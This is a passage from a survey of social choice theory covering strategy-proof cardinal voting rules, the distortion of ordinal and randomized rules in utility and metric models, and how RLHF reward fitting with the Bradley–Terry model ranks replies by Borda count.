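To achieve 94% of the best welfare, a rule must elect A with a probability of at least 0.54. Voter 1, who prefers B, then has an expected utility of at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838. Suppose that voter 1 instead claims that A is worth almost nothing. On the reported numbers B is best, with 2 against 1.6 for A and 1 for C, so the rule must reach 94% of 2, or 1.88. Reported welfare can therefore fall short of 2 by at most 0.12. Each unit of probability on A adds 0.4 to this shortfall, and each unit on C adds 1. Voter 1's true utility falls by only 0.3 for each unit on A and by 1 for each unit on C, so voter 1 also loses at most 0.12. The lie thus gives voter 1 at least 0.88, which is more than the truth does. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen extend the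 result to more voters and options. The gap between 0.660 and 0.94 is wide, and they point out that nobody had found a description of all strategy-proof cardinal rules like Gibbard's for ordinal ones.

The guarantees become much weaker as the number of options m grows. No strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings, or only one random ballot, can guarantee more than a constant times m^(−2/3) of the best welfare. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a rule with a guarantee of order m^(−3/4), and Lee's *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2013) gives one that achieves order m^(−2/3). Lee's rule draws a random ballot and tosses a coin. On heads the ballot's favourite wins, and on tails the winner is chosen at random from its top m^(1/3) options, which means the top ten if there are 1,000. The rule uses only the ballot's ranking, so with many options, using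 numerical scores from a single ballot cannot improve the order of the guarantee. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen left open whether combining scores from several ballots could.

Another convention, which makes each voter's values sum to 1, leads to a similar conclusion. *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) shows that every strategy-proof rule, even one that uses numbers and lotteries, has a distortion (the inverse of the welfare ratio) of at least order √m. Strategy-proof ordinal rules come within a factor of √(log m) of this limit. Honest voting would not help ordinal rules much, because the best lottery rule based on rankings has a distortion of order √m even when nobody lies, according to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025). Numbers become much more useful if the rule only has to be nearly strategy-proof. Bhaskar and Ghosh give a rule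 that allows a small gain from lying and has a distortion close to 1.

### Truth-telling as an equilibrium

Under a strategy-proof rule, truth-telling is best for a voter whatever ballots the others cast, however unlikely those ballots are. Kim requires only that a rule be truthful in equilibrium, meaning that truth-telling is best on average for a voter who expects everyone else to be truthful. In Kim's model, voters know the distribution of utilities in the population but not one another's utilities, and each voter's utilities are independent of everyone else's. Kim also assumes that the options are symmetric in advance, so that every ranking is equally likely and intensities have the same distribution whatever the ranking.

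Under these assumptions, Kim calls an ordinal rule efficient if no other ordinal rule gives every voter a higher expected utility. The efficient rules are scoring rules whose points are the expected utilities of each rank, as in the theorem of Apesteguia and colleagues, except that some voters' points may carry more weight than others'. Kim shows that their assumption of honest ballots is unnecessary here. Any efficient ordinal rule can be made truthful in equilibrium, with each voter's expected utility unchanged, by changing only how it breaks ties so that no option is favoured.

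This works because the options are symmetric. Before a voter submits a ballot, each option is equally likely to be ahead on the other ballots, so the option the voter gives the most points has the best chance of winning, the next has the second-best chance, and so on. A false ranking only assigns these same chances to the wrong options.

Borda's rule can reward a dishonest ballot if some options are more popular in advance. Suppose there are two voters and b and c are popular, so a voter with the ranking a, b, c expects the other ballot to be c, b, a. An honest ballot produces a three-way tie. Reporting b, a, c makes b win with 1.5 points, against 1 for c and 0.5 for a, so a voter who likes b almost as much as a would rather lie.

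### Two scores for the middle option

Kim's main example restores the symmetry and has two voters and three options. Each voter's best option is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and the middle one is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The best ordinal rule is Borda's, which gives 1, 1/2 and 0 points to a voter's first, second and third choices, and truthful voting is an equilibrium under it.

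Range voting would produce more welfare if voters scored honestly, but they would not. If the other voter is honest, a voter's best score for the middle option is 1 when its true value is above 3/4 and 0 when it is below 3/4, so anyone with an intermediate opinion has a reason to exaggerate.

Kim's solution is to ask for less detail. A voter ranks the options and then says whether the middle option is worth more or less than a cut-off. The middle option receives the average value for that group as its points, and the option with the most points wins. The cut-off has to be chosen carefully. With a cut-off of 1/2 the points would be 0.75 or 0.25, and voters who value the middle option between 0.5 and 0.75 would do better by claiming a low value. With a cut-off of 1/√2, or about 0.707, the points are 0.854 or 0.354. A voter with the ranking a, b, c then faces these chances:

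| Points for b | a wins | b wins | c wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.854 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| 0.354 | 66.7% | 27.4% | 5.9% |

Choosing the higher score lowers the probability of a by 14.2 percentage points and that of c by 5.9, and raises the probability of b by 20.1. The voter gains from this if b's utility is more than 14.2/20.1, or about 0.707, which is the cut-off. This is the same kind of trade as in the quadratic lottery, but with one step instead of a continuous range, and the uncertainty comes mostly from the other voter's ballot.

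The extra information matters in two situations. If one voter ranks a, b, c and the other b, a, c, Borda's rule ties a and b. The two-score rule favours the voter who would mind losing more, and expected welfare rises from 1.5 to 1.604. If the voters have opposite rankings, a, b, c and c, b, a, Borda's rule leaves a three-way tie. The two-score rule elects the compromise b if at least one voter gives it the high score, and otherwise draws between a and c, which raises expected welfare from 1 to 1.146. Averaged over all rankings, the totals are:

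| Rule | Expected welfare of the two voters | Truthful in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 108/72 | Yes |
| Borda's rule | 114/72 | Yes |
| Two scores, cut-off 0.707 | 117/72 | Yes |
| Range voting, if voters were honest | 118/72 | No |

Asking voters one binary question raises welfare by only about 2.6% over Borda's rule, but that is three quarters of the small amount of welfare that Borda's rule loses by ignoring how strongly voters feel.

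Kim proves that, with at least five voters whose utilities follow the same distribution, some cardinal rule that is truthful in equilibrium beats every ordinal rule. The result also holds for two or four voters if the second-ranked option is on average worth no more than the midpoint between the first and the third. With three options, the winning rule belongs to a family that Roger Myerson described in 2002, in which every voter gives the middle option one of two scores. Ordinary voting fixes that score at 0, Borda's rule at 1/2 and negative voting at 1. Approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like, allows either 0 or 1, so it already collects some information about how much voters care.

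With more than three options, Kim's rule uses the extra question only when all voters have the same top three. This almost never happens in a large electorate, so the improvement that the proof guarantees may be tiny. The organisers also need to know the distribution of utilities. If they set the cut-off for the wrong distribution, voters near the cut-off will misreport.

Symmetry between the options is an even stronger assumption, since real committees usually know which options are popular. Kim cites a theorem of Majumdar and Sen for the case without symmetry. For almost every distribution of independent preferences, a deterministic ordinal rule that always elects a unanimous favourite can be truthful in equilibrium only if it is a dictatorship. If the options lie on a line, such as possible tax rates, and every voter prefers options closer to their own favourite, other rules are possible,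 but Kim proves that they must ignore everything in a voter's ranking except the favourite.

### When asking only for rankings loses nothing

Information about intensity can help in all these comparisons because they judge rules by welfare. Carroll asks whether it can also help a planner whose goal depends only on rankings. It can in the example with four outcomes, where the planner succeeds only by letting the person choose between an even chance of a or d and an even chance of b or c. Someone who ranks the outcomes a, b, c, d and values them at 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 prefers the lottery over b and c, by 0.85 to 0.5. If the same person kept that ranking but valued b and c at 0.2 and 0.1, they would prefer the lottery over a and d, by 0.5 to 0.15.

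This solution requires people to know how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Suppose a second committee member has studied outcome d and knows whether it would be dreadful or merely dull for the first member. The first member still ranks a, b, c, d, but may regret either choice of lottery after hearing what the second member knows. The committee could let the second member's report determine the choice of lottery, but the second member also cares which outcome wins and may report whatever leads to the lottery they prefer.

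Carroll's theorem concerns situations of this kind, in which people know their own rankings but their preferences over lotteries may depend on what others know. It requires a mechanism to be truthful ex post, meaning that nobody would regret telling the truth after learning everyone else's information, as long as the others were truthful too. If the planner's goal depends only on rankings, and for every possible pattern of dependence some mechanism achieves it, then an ordinal mechanism achieves it too. A planner who wants this much robustness therefore loses nothing by asking only for rankings.

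Carroll argues that people are often unsure how strong their own preferences are, and that other people's information may affect their judgment. Some modest dependence on others' information is also realistic in most applications, and the theorem holds even if the planner considers only arbitrarily small amounts of it. Still, the case for ordinal mechanisms rests on requiring that the same goal be achievable under every pattern of dependence. A planner who is confident that people know how strong their preferences are can learn about that strength by having them choose between two lotteries.

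The theorem also requires strict preferences over outcomes. This suits an election, but not the assignment of one item to each person, where people don't care which of the other items their neighbours receive. Carroll's second version of the theorem covers such cases and also allows people who don't maximise expected utility. An ordinal mechanism gives these people no reason to lie, because the lottery they get by reporting truthfully stochastically dominates the alternatives, and they need only prefer higher chances of better outcomes. A cardinal mechanism that relies on expected utility may give them a reason to lie.

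### Continuity in the reported numbers

*Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) offers a different defense of ordinal rules. In its model, people know their utilities and can report any positive numbers, without scaling them from 0 to 1. The paper shows that a strategy-proof rule must ignore the zero and the unit of each person's utilities, except possibly in rare borderline cases. There are no exceptions if the chosen lottery also changes continuously when someone's numbers change but their ranking does not. If the lottery changes uniformly continuously, the rule must use only the rankings.

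Uniform continuity means that two reports with the same ranking must produce nearly the same lottery whenever their numbers are close enough, and the threshold for "close enough" is the same for every such pair. If we multiply two utility functions with the same ranking by the same small positive number, neither lottery changes, because the unit of utility doesn't matter. But a small enough multiplier brings the two sets of numbers as close together as we like, so the lotteries must be identical.

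The quadratic lottery is continuous, because small enough changes to any given report have small effects, but it is not uniformly continuous. The reports (0.001, 0.0009, 0) and (0.001, 0.0001, 0) differ by less than 0.001, but rescaling puts the middle option at 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Its chance of being chosen falls from 46.7% to 20%. Carroll calls uniform continuity a strong condition, and notes that extending it across different rankings would force a rule to give everyone the same lottery.

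Whether the condition is reasonable depends on what the numbers mean. If they are travel times to possible sites for a library, as in one of Ehlers and colleagues' examples, then people who would save only seconds are nearly indifferent, and it makes sense to treat them all almost alike. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whose unit is arbitrary, a tiny number does not indicate a weak preference. Feige and Tennenholtz value continuity because people who are unsure of their utilities might agonise over nearly identical reports that lead to very different lotteries. The quadratic lottery avoids this problem once reports are on the scale from 0 to 1. Kim's two-score rule does not, because a voter's chance of getting the middle option jumps from 27.4% to 47.6% at the cut-off, although a voter exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between the two scores.

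## Electing a winner when the utilities are hidden

Voters who rank the options honestly can still elect a bad winner, because their ballots don't show how much they care. Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed distortion in 2006 to measure this loss. For a given set of ballots, it is the ratio of the best option's welfare to the winner's, under the worst utilities consistent with those ballots. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible ballots.

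Without a common scale for utilities, every rule that uses only rankings has infinite distortion, so most researchers assume that each voter's utilities are nonnegative and sum to 1.

### One winner from rankings alone

Suppose 900 voters choose among ten options. They form nine groups of 100, and each group ranks a different option first. All 900 rank the tenth option, b, second. A deterministic rule must elect either b or one of the nine favourites.

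Each voter may value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, in which case b has a welfare of 0 and each favourite has 100. Borda's rule elects b on these ballots, so its distortion is infinite.

Electing a favourite, say a, is also risky. Perhaps the 100 voters who rank a first like all ten options equally, so that each option is worth 0.1 to them, while everyone else values their own favourite and b at 0.5 each. Then a has a welfare of 100 × 0.1 = 10, and b has 10 + 800 × 0.5 = 410, which is 41 times as much. With m options and m − 1 groups of g voters, a has g/m and b has g/m + (m − 2)g/2, so the ratio is

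m(m − 2)/2 + 1.

Ordinary voting comes close to this limit. Suppose its winner w is first on a share p of the ballots, where p is at least 1/m. Voters who rank w first value no rival x more than w. At most a share p of voters rank x first, and they may value it at 1. Voters who rank neither w nor x first prefer something else to x, so they value x at no more than 1/2. Per voter, x's welfare therefore exceeds w's by at most p + (1 − 2p)/2 = 1/2. Voters value their first choice at 1/m or more, and at least 1/m of them rank w first, so w's welfare per voter is at least 1/m². The distortion of ordinary voting is therefore at most m²/2 + 1, or 51 for ten options. Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, credit Caragiannis and co-authors with showing that the best deterministic rule has a distortion of order m².

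The result here depends on how utilities are scaled. If each voter's best option is worth 1 and the worst 0, electing a in the example gives a welfare of at least 100 and electing b gives at most 900, so the ratio of b's welfare to a's is at most 9.

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian et al., 2026) shows how to find the worst utilities for any given ballots. The search needs to cover only utilities in which each voter divides a total of 1 equally among their top r options and values the rest at 0, and r can differ from voter to voter. Any other utility function consistent with a voter's ranking is a weighted average of these. For example, the values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 20% of (1, 0, 0), 20% of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 60% of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). To test whether the distortion exceeds some number d, we add up each voter's utility for a rival minus d times their utility for the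 winner, and check whether the sum is positive. If a weighted average gives a positive sum, at least one of the functions in it gives a sum at least as large.

On Borda's 21 ballots, A wins an ordinary vote and C wins on points. The worst case for electing C is that A's eight supporters value only A, B's seven value only B, and C's six value all three candidates equally. A then has a welfare of 8 + 2 = 10 and C has 2, so electing C has a distortion of 5. The same method gives 5.07 for B and 4.75 for A. A is therefore the safest choice by this measure, even though 13 of the 21 electors rank it last. This is because a candidate is certain of some welfare only from the voters who rank it first, and A has the most of those.

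### How lotteries reduce the loss

The worst utilities depend on which option wins, so a rule can limit the loss by choosing the winner at random from several options. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that even the best lottery has a distortion of at least order √m for m options. For example, if there are 100 options and ten equal groups of voters, each group with a different favourite, any lottery must give at least one of the ten favourites a chance of at most 1/10. If that favourite's supporters value nothing else, and all other voters value the 100 options equally, at 0.01 each, its welfare per voter is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The lottery achieves at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the favourite's welfare is at least 5.7 times as high.

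We can also guarantee a loss of this order by drawing from a "stable" lottery. A lottery is stable if, when we draw k options from it, then for any option x, on average at most 1/(k + 1) of the voters prefer x to all k of them. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, explain why a stable lottery always exists. Imagine a game in which an attacker picks one option, a defender draws k options, and a random voter chooses a favourite among all k + 1. A defender who knew the attacker's lottery could draw from the same lottery, and the attacker's option would then be the favourite with probability 1/(k + 1). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the defender has a lottery that does equally well without knowing the attacker's.

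The mechanism tosses a coin. On heads, it draws one of the 100 options at random, which gives an expected welfare of 0.01 per voter whatever the utilities are. On tails, it draws one option from a stable lottery with k = 10. Let x be the best option, and suppose we draw ten options from the stable lottery.

- On average, at most 1/11 of the voters prefer x to all ten. They contribute at most 1/11 to x's welfare per voter, which is less than ten times 0.01.
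- All other voters like at least one of the ten as much as x. Their welfare from x is therefore at most the combined welfare of the ten options, which is on average ten times that of a single draw.

The welfare of x is thus at most ten times the sum of what heads and tails achieve, and so at most 20 times the coin toss's average. In general, with m options, the distortion is at most 2√m. Ebadian and three co-authors published a rule of this kind in 2022, which settled that the lowest distortion a randomized rule can guarantee is of order √m. A deterministic rule with 100 options has a distortion of at least 4,901.

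Bounds of this kind are of little use for elections with few options, so Ebadian and colleagues computed the distortion of several rules for up to five options. In a lottery with points, an option's chance of winning is proportional to its total points. This amounts to drawing a random ballot and electing the option at a random rank on it, so these lotteries are also strategy-proof.

| Rule | 2 options | 3 | 4 | 5 |
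|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| Favourite on a random ballot | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Lottery with Borda points | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 3.15 |
| Lottery with harmonic points | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Best lottery with points | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| No lottery can do better than | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

Boutilier and colleagues introduced harmonic points, which are 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. An option in third place can be worth at most 1/3 to a voter, because two other options are worth at least as much and the voter's utilities sum to 1. An option's harmonic score is therefore the highest welfare it could have.

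Ebadian and colleagues also give a linear program that finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for any set of ballots. For Borda's election, the best lottery gives A about 30%, B 33% and C 37%, and its distortion is 1.82. Choosing among the three with equal probability, without reading the ballots, has a distortion of 1.90. In this election, then, protection against the worst case comes almost entirely from randomizing.

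### Costs as distances

Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proposed another model in 2015, in which voters and options are points in some unknown space. The distance between a voter and an option measures how bad the option is for that voter, so voters rank closer options higher. The space can have any number of dimensions, and the distances need only satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distortion is now the total distance from the voters to the elected option divided by the smallest such total for any option, in the worst case.

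Suppose two candidates, a and b, are a distance of 2 apart, and half the voters prefer each. A deterministic rule must choose one, say a. But b's supporters may all be at b's position, while a's supporters are midway between the two. The voters' average distance is then (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 to a and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 to b, so the distortion is at least 3. A lottery must give one candidate a chance of at least 1/2. If that candidate is a, the expected average distance with the same voter positions is at least 1, so a lottery has a distortion of at least 2.

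The loss doesn't grow with the number of options because distances connect one voter's preferences to another's. In the utility model, a's supporters may be almost indifferent while b's supporters care enormously. In the distance model, anyone who prefers a to b must be at least half as far from b as a is. If a is very far from b's supporters, then either a and b are far apart or b is far from its own supporters too. In both cases the voters' total distance from b is also large, so electing a can't be arbitrarily worse.

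Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found the first deterministic rule with a distortion of 3 in 2020, and Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a much simpler one, Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns, each removing one point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the option that loses the last point wins.

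The proof that this rule achieves 3 is short. Let w be the winner and o any other option. When a voter v removes a point from an option x, w still has a point, so v likes w at least as much as x. That point originally came from some voter u who ranks x first. There are as many points as voters, so this pairs every v with a different u. Then

distance(v, w) ≤ distance(v, x) ≤ distance(v, o) + distance(o, u) + distance(u, x) ≤ distance(v, o) + 2 × distance(u, o).

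The last step holds because u is at least as close to x as to o. Summing over all the pairs shows that w's total cost is at most three times o's.

Under Plurality Veto, A starts Borda's election with 8 points, B with 7 and C with 6. If the electors take turns in the order of his table, C wins. Other orders can elect B, but none can elect A, because 13 electors remove points from A for as long as it has any. Yet A has the lowest distortion in the utility model.

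Older rules do worse. Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most majority votes against single rivals, has a distortion of 5. Cai and colleagues trace it to the 13th-century philosopher Ramon Llull and note that no other rule from before this research does as well. The distortion of Borda's rule grows without limit as the number of options increases. Suppose there are ten options, and just under nine tenths of the voters stand at option o and rank it first and b second. The remaining voters are midway between o and b, and rank b first and o last. The other eight options are at the same place as b. Borda's rule elects b, whose total distance from the voters is almost 19 times that of o. For m options, the ratio approaches 2m − 1.

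### Better lotteries and shorter ones

Electing the favourite on a random ballot has a distortion just below 3, and for years nobody could improve on 3 by a fixed amount. Charikar and co-authors achieved 2.753 in 2024. In 2026, a series of papers reduced this to 2.5, then to 2.1441 (*Draw, Then Draw*) and 2.1248 (Cai and colleagues). No lottery can do better than about 2.1126, so the remaining gap is below 0.013.

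These last two results use stable lotteries. With k = 1, the attacker and defender each draw one option, so only the share of voters who prefer one to the other matters, and the distortion is 3. With a very large k, the lottery approaches random favourite, which depends only on voters' first choices. Intermediate values balance the two, and k = 2 lowers the distortion to 7/3. *Draw, Then Draw* makes k random, and Cai and colleagues replace k with a continuous function that sets how much weight the rule gives to each part of a ballot.

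A lottery can achieve much of this without full rankings. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) lists the best possible distortion for lotteries that use different kinds of information. It is 4 if the organisers know only which option wins each pairwise vote, 3 if they also know the size of each majority, and 7/3 if they know how voters rank every set of three. Complete ballots could lower the 7/3 by at most about 0.22.

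Such lotteries may give small chances to many candidates, including some whom most voters find unacceptable, and they are hard to explain and audit. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore have the organisers publish only a short list, possibly with repeated names, and draw one entry at random. They prove that a list whose length doesn't depend on the number of voters or candidates is enough to bring the distortion below 3. They also show that any candidate a stable lottery with k = 1 could pick has a distortion below 8.124, which limits the damage from an unlucky draw.

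*Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that a lottery over two candidates can guarantee a distortion below 3 if their chances can differ. For elections in general, the proven improvement is too small to matter in practice. But if one candidate is the favourite of half the voters, a lottery between that candidate and a suitable second one has a distortion of at most 7/3. No lottery over two candidates can guarantee less than 7/3 in every election.

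### Options that arrive one at a time

A hiring committee may interview applicants in turn and have to decide after each interview whether to keep its current choice or switch to the newcomer. It can't go back to anyone it has rejected. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that deterministic rules can have very high distortion in this setting, even when each voter's utilities sum to 1. Suppose every newcomer wins over half of the current choice's supporters and everyone else ranks the newcomer last. Whether or not the committee switches, its choice then has half as many supporters as before. Eventually the committee holds an option that only one member ranks first, and it has lost the popular options it passed over. With n voters and m options, the distortion can reach about 2mn/3. For 1,024 voters and 12 options this is more than 8,000, compared with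 at most 73 for ordinary voting, where all the options are available at once.

The loss is much smaller in the distance model. No deterministic rule can do better than √13 (about 3.61), even with three options. Ghasemi and colleagues give a rule that achieves 2 + √5 (about 4.24) for any number of options.

Lotteries need not lose anything when options arrive one at a time. To elect the favourite on a random ballot, the committee can draw one member in advance and always keep that member's favourite so far. Each option then has the same chance of winning as if the committee had waited until the end. Ghasemi and colleagues show that a similar procedure works for any lottery in which a new option never increases the chances of an old one. Harmonic points meet this condition.

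### Asking for a few numbers

Organisers could collect rankings and then ask each voter for a few utilities. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) begins with a rule that asks each voter only how much they value their favourite. The rule adds up the answers for each option and elects the one with the largest total. With m options, the winner's total is at least 1/m of the sum of all the answers. The best option's welfare can't exceed that sum, so the distortion is at most m. In the example with 900 voters, a's supporters would answer 0.1 and everyone else 0.5. One of the other favourites would win, with a welfare of 60 against 410 for b, a ratio of about 7 instead of 41.

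More questions allow a finer estimate. Suppose there are 1,024 options. After learning the value of a voter's favourite, the organisers look for the lowest-ranked option worth at least 1/32 as much. They ask about the option in the middle of the ranking, then about the one in the middle of whichever half contains the option they are looking for, and so on, which takes ten questions. They then treat the options from second place down to this one as worth exactly 1/32 of the favourite, and every option below it as worth nothing.

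The estimates can miss value in two ways. An option above the cut-off may be worth up to 32 times its estimate. Voters may also attach some value to options below the cut-off, but less than 1/32 of what their favourites are worth. The favourites together are worth at most 1,024 times the winner's welfare, so this missed value is at most 32 times the winner's welfare. The distortion is therefore at most 32 + 32 = 64. With nine cut-offs, at 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/512, the same argument gives 2 + 2 = 4 and takes at most 91 questions per voter. In general, about (log m)² questions per voter are enough for a distortion that doesn't grow with m. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, prove that at least order log m are necessary, and nobody has closed the gap between these two bounds.

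Ebadian and Shah reduce the distortion to order √m with two well-chosen questions per voter. A lottery achieves the same order, but their method uses no randomness. They first ask each voter the value of their favourite option, and weight the voters by their answers. They then find a set of about √m options such that, for any option outside it, only voters with a small share of the total weight prefer that option to everything in the set. The second question asks each voter the value of their favourite within the set. With a fixed number λ of questions per voter, the distortion is of order m^(1/λ), and no deterministic method can improve on that order.

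Voters can answer with rough estimates of their utilities. Amanatidis and colleagues show that if every answer is within a fixed factor of the truth, the distortion increases only by a fixed factor. However, these methods use the numbers as reported, so voters must answer in a common unit, such as hours saved. The methods also give voters no reason to answer honestly.

### Ballots that mark strong preferences

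A simpler way to collect some information about intensity is to let voters mark certain steps in their ranking as large. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies this ballot in the distance model. A voter marks a step as large if their distance to the better option is at most a fraction α of their distance to the next one. For α = 1/2, the better option must be at most half as far away.

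When two candidates tie, marks for strong preferences can settle which one to elect. If only b's supporters mark their preference as strong, b's social cost is at most 1.4 times a's. If both sides do so, the distortion is 2 whichever candidate wins. Both figures are better than 3, but they rely on voters marking every strong preference and no others. If marking is voluntary, everyone may leave the ballot unmarked, and the bound is then 3 again.

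Even compulsory marks help less when there are many options, because unmarked steps compound. With α = 1/2, each unmarked step may almost double the distance, so the sixth option on a ballot with no marks may be nearly 32 times as far away as the first. Abbaszadeh and colleagues prove that with ten options no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.88 at this α. Their rule does much better if every voter's first marked step comes near the top of the ballot. They expect this in practice because people tend to see a few options as good and many as bad.

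In some elections with ten options and α = 1/2, a rule that ignores voters' marks has at least 2.8 times the distortion of one that uses them, even if marking is voluntary. So although voluntary marks can't improve the guarantee for all elections, they can greatly improve the choice in some.

### How typical the worst cases are

Boutilier and colleagues studied three ways of evaluating rules and called the worst-case one "certainly the least practical". The utilities that produce the worst case are often bizarre. In the election with 900 voters, candidate a is a bad choice only if its supporters don't care who wins, while everyone else is as happy with b as with their own favourite.

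The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. Suppose every voter gets an extra utility of 1 from having any winner rather than a vacant post. The welfare of b is then 1,310 and that of a is 910, so the ratio falls from 41 to 1.44, although nobody's preferences between the ten options have changed. Distances have a natural zero, which makes a distortion of 3 easier to interpret.

If utilities are independent random draws, the best rule is a scoring rule, and for uniform draws it is Borda's. But this setting hardly tests a rule. Caragiannis and Fehrs note that with uniform values between 0 and 1, picking an option without looking at the ballots achieves at least half the best possible welfare on average. With 1,000 voters and ten options, each option's total is about 500 and the highest is typically about 514, so ignoring the ballots loses about 3% of the best possible welfare.

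The loss can also be large when voters' values are drawn at random. Caragiannis and Fehrs consider voters who value each option at 1 with a tiny probability and at 0 otherwise. The probability is so small that, on average, only one voter in the whole electorate values any option at 1. Everyone else ranks the options at random, which hides the one ballot that matters. With 100 options and 3,000 voters, the best option has on average at least 15 times the welfare of the winner under any rule that uses only rankings. For such yes-or-no values, asking each voter one question is enough to reduce the average loss to a constant, however rare the 1s are. In a real election, though, most of these indifferent voters would probably not vote.

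Organisers normally need to know how utilities are distributed to design a scoring rule that does well on average. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) studies a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. It gives each rank the average utility that rank would have if every utility were set by a fair coin toss, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With five options, the points are 1, 0.83, 0.5, 0.17 and 0 after rescaling to run from 1 to 0. According to Caragiannis and Fehrs, this rule comes close to the best one for any distribution of utilities between 0 and 1. Boutilier and colleagues tested scoring rules on simulated voters and a real data set, and found that Borda's rule and several others lost very little welfare.

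Cai and colleagues defend judging rules by their worst case, arguing that a rule whose choice is nearly best in every space consistent with the ballots is unlikely to behave unreasonably. They don't claim that voters really occupy points in a particular space.

The organisers can also calculate the guarantee for the ballots they received, which is often much better than the worst-case guarantee. In the distance model, suppose that a share r of the voters rank a first, and that o is the best option. By the triangle inequality, the distance between a and o is at most 2/r times the average cost of o. Electing a instead of o adds nothing to the cost of the voters who rank a first and at most this distance to the cost of each other voter, so the distortion is at most 2/r − 1. This is 3 if half the voters rank a first, 2.33 for 60% and 1.22 for 90%. The utility model has no comparable guarantee.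 With ten options, a candidate whom 60% of voters rank first may still have less than a seventh of the welfare of a rival, if those voters like all ten options equally and the other 40% care only about the rival.

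## Training language models from pairwise comparisons

Organisers can also learn how much people care without asking for numbers or marks, provided that people sometimes answer inconsistently. The statistical method behind many chatbots depends on this inconsistency. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two replies to the same question and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a reward model, which gives every reply a number. They then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards without straying far from its original behaviour.

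When people disagree, a single set of rewards has to settle the disagreement somehow, so fitting the rewards amounts to using a voting rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this is true even if the designers mean to stay neutral.

### How inconsistent answers reveal intensity

The most common way to fit rewards, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the Bradley–Terry model. In this model a person usually chooses the reply they like better but sometimes makes a mistake, and mistakes are rarer when the difference in utility is larger:

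chance of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(x) − u(y)]))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The number β measures how closely a person's choices follow utilities. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either reply, and at a very large β they almost always pick the better one. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person picks the worst possible reply over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. That person picks the better reply 61% of the time if it is better by 0.1 and 91% of the time if it is better by 0.5.

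Inverting the formula gives the difference in utility as the logarithm of the odds divided by β. Suppose we ask one person many times and they choose a over b 61% of the time and b over c 98.4% of the time. The differences are then 0.1 and 0.9, so on a scale with c at 0 and a at 1, b is worth 0.9. Adding a constant to all three utilities would not change these percentages, so they determine the utilities only up to an additive constant.

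This method fails if the person never makes a mistake. Someone who always chooses a over b and b over c gives the same answers whether b is worth 0.9 or 0.1. The estimates also depend on the assumed curve being right, and a careless person's answers look like those of someone with weak preferences. Comparing the strength of different people's preferences therefore requires assuming that β is the same for everyone.

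### The fitted rewards and Borda's count

Developers pool answers from many people, rarely asking one person the same question many times, and fit one set of rewards to all the answers as if a single person had given them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that these rewards rank the replies by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

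The proof is short. The fitting procedure looks for the rewards r that make the observed answers most probable. If x wins more often than the rewards predict, raising r(x) improves the fit, and if x wins less often, lowering r(x) does. At the best fit, the two must therefore agree for every x:

sum over y of 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x) − r(y)])) = sum over y of the share of people who choose x over y.

The right-hand side is x's Borda count divided by the number of people. If we add half a win to both sides for x compared with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(x) for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda count has a higher reward.

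An example by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, shows what this can lead to. Five people compare colours. Three rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward, although a majority puts blue first. Solving the equations gives red a reward of 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24, which fit the answers like this:

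| Comparison | Share who choose the first colour | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

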